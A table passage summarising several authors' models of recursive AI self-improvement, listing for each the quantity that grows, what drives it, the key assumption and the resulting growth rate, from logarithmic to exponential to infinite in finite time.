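| Mahoney | Information content of the nth program | The seed alone | Each program determines the next | At most logarithmic in n |
| Chalmers | Intelligence | Each generation's skill at design | Design skill rises in proportion to intelligence | Exponential in the number of generations, if δ is a ratio |
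| Yudkowsky, fizzle | Return on cognitive work | Reinvested returns | Each gain multiplies the work required | Return per round almost constant |
| Yudkowsky, researchers on computers | Computing speed | Researchers who speed up with their computers | Speed doubles with every 18 months of subjective time | Infinite in finite time |
| Hines, system alone | Capability | The system's own capability | Growth is proportional to capability | Exponential |
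| Hines, two-part system | Speed of the whole system | The system's own capability | One part never changes | Exponential, then levels off |
| Wang | Steps to the best of n programs | Random candidates and precomputed scores | The scores are perfect | Cost roughly logarithmic in n |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Algorithmic efficiency and capability | AI research, with constant human labour and computing power | Total elasticity below, at or above 1 | Slowing, exponential or accelerating; current estimate below the threshold |
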